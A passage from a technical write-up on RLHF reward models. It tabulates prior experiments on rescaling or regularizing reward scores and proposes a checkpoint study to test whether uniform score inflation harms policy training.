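| Experiment | Same ranking? | Equal distance? | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, several values of β | yes | yes | strength of the KL penalty |
| Wang and colleagues, log-sigmoid | yes | yes | relative sizes of the gaps |
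| Fu and colleagues, two linear rescalings | yes | no | scale relative to β |
| Razin and colleagues, compressed gold reward | same as gold | no | relative sizes of the gaps |
| Hong and colleagues, batch sum-to-zero penalty | no | no | ranking or scale |
| Zhu and colleagues, Iterative Data Smoothing | no | no | ranking or scale |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, noisy labels | no | no | ranking or scale |

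Several of the most striking improvements in gold reward are in rows where the ranking also changed, and none of these rows can show that smaller scores were the cause. To test this directly, researchers could save one reward model at several points in a long training run and keep only the checkpoints that rank responses almost identically. They would then train policies against each checkpoint at several values of β, with and without dividing its scores by a fitted temperature. If the curves of gold reward against KL divergence coincide after division but not before, uniform inflation was harming training itself. If they still differ after division, the gaps between scores must have grown unevenly.
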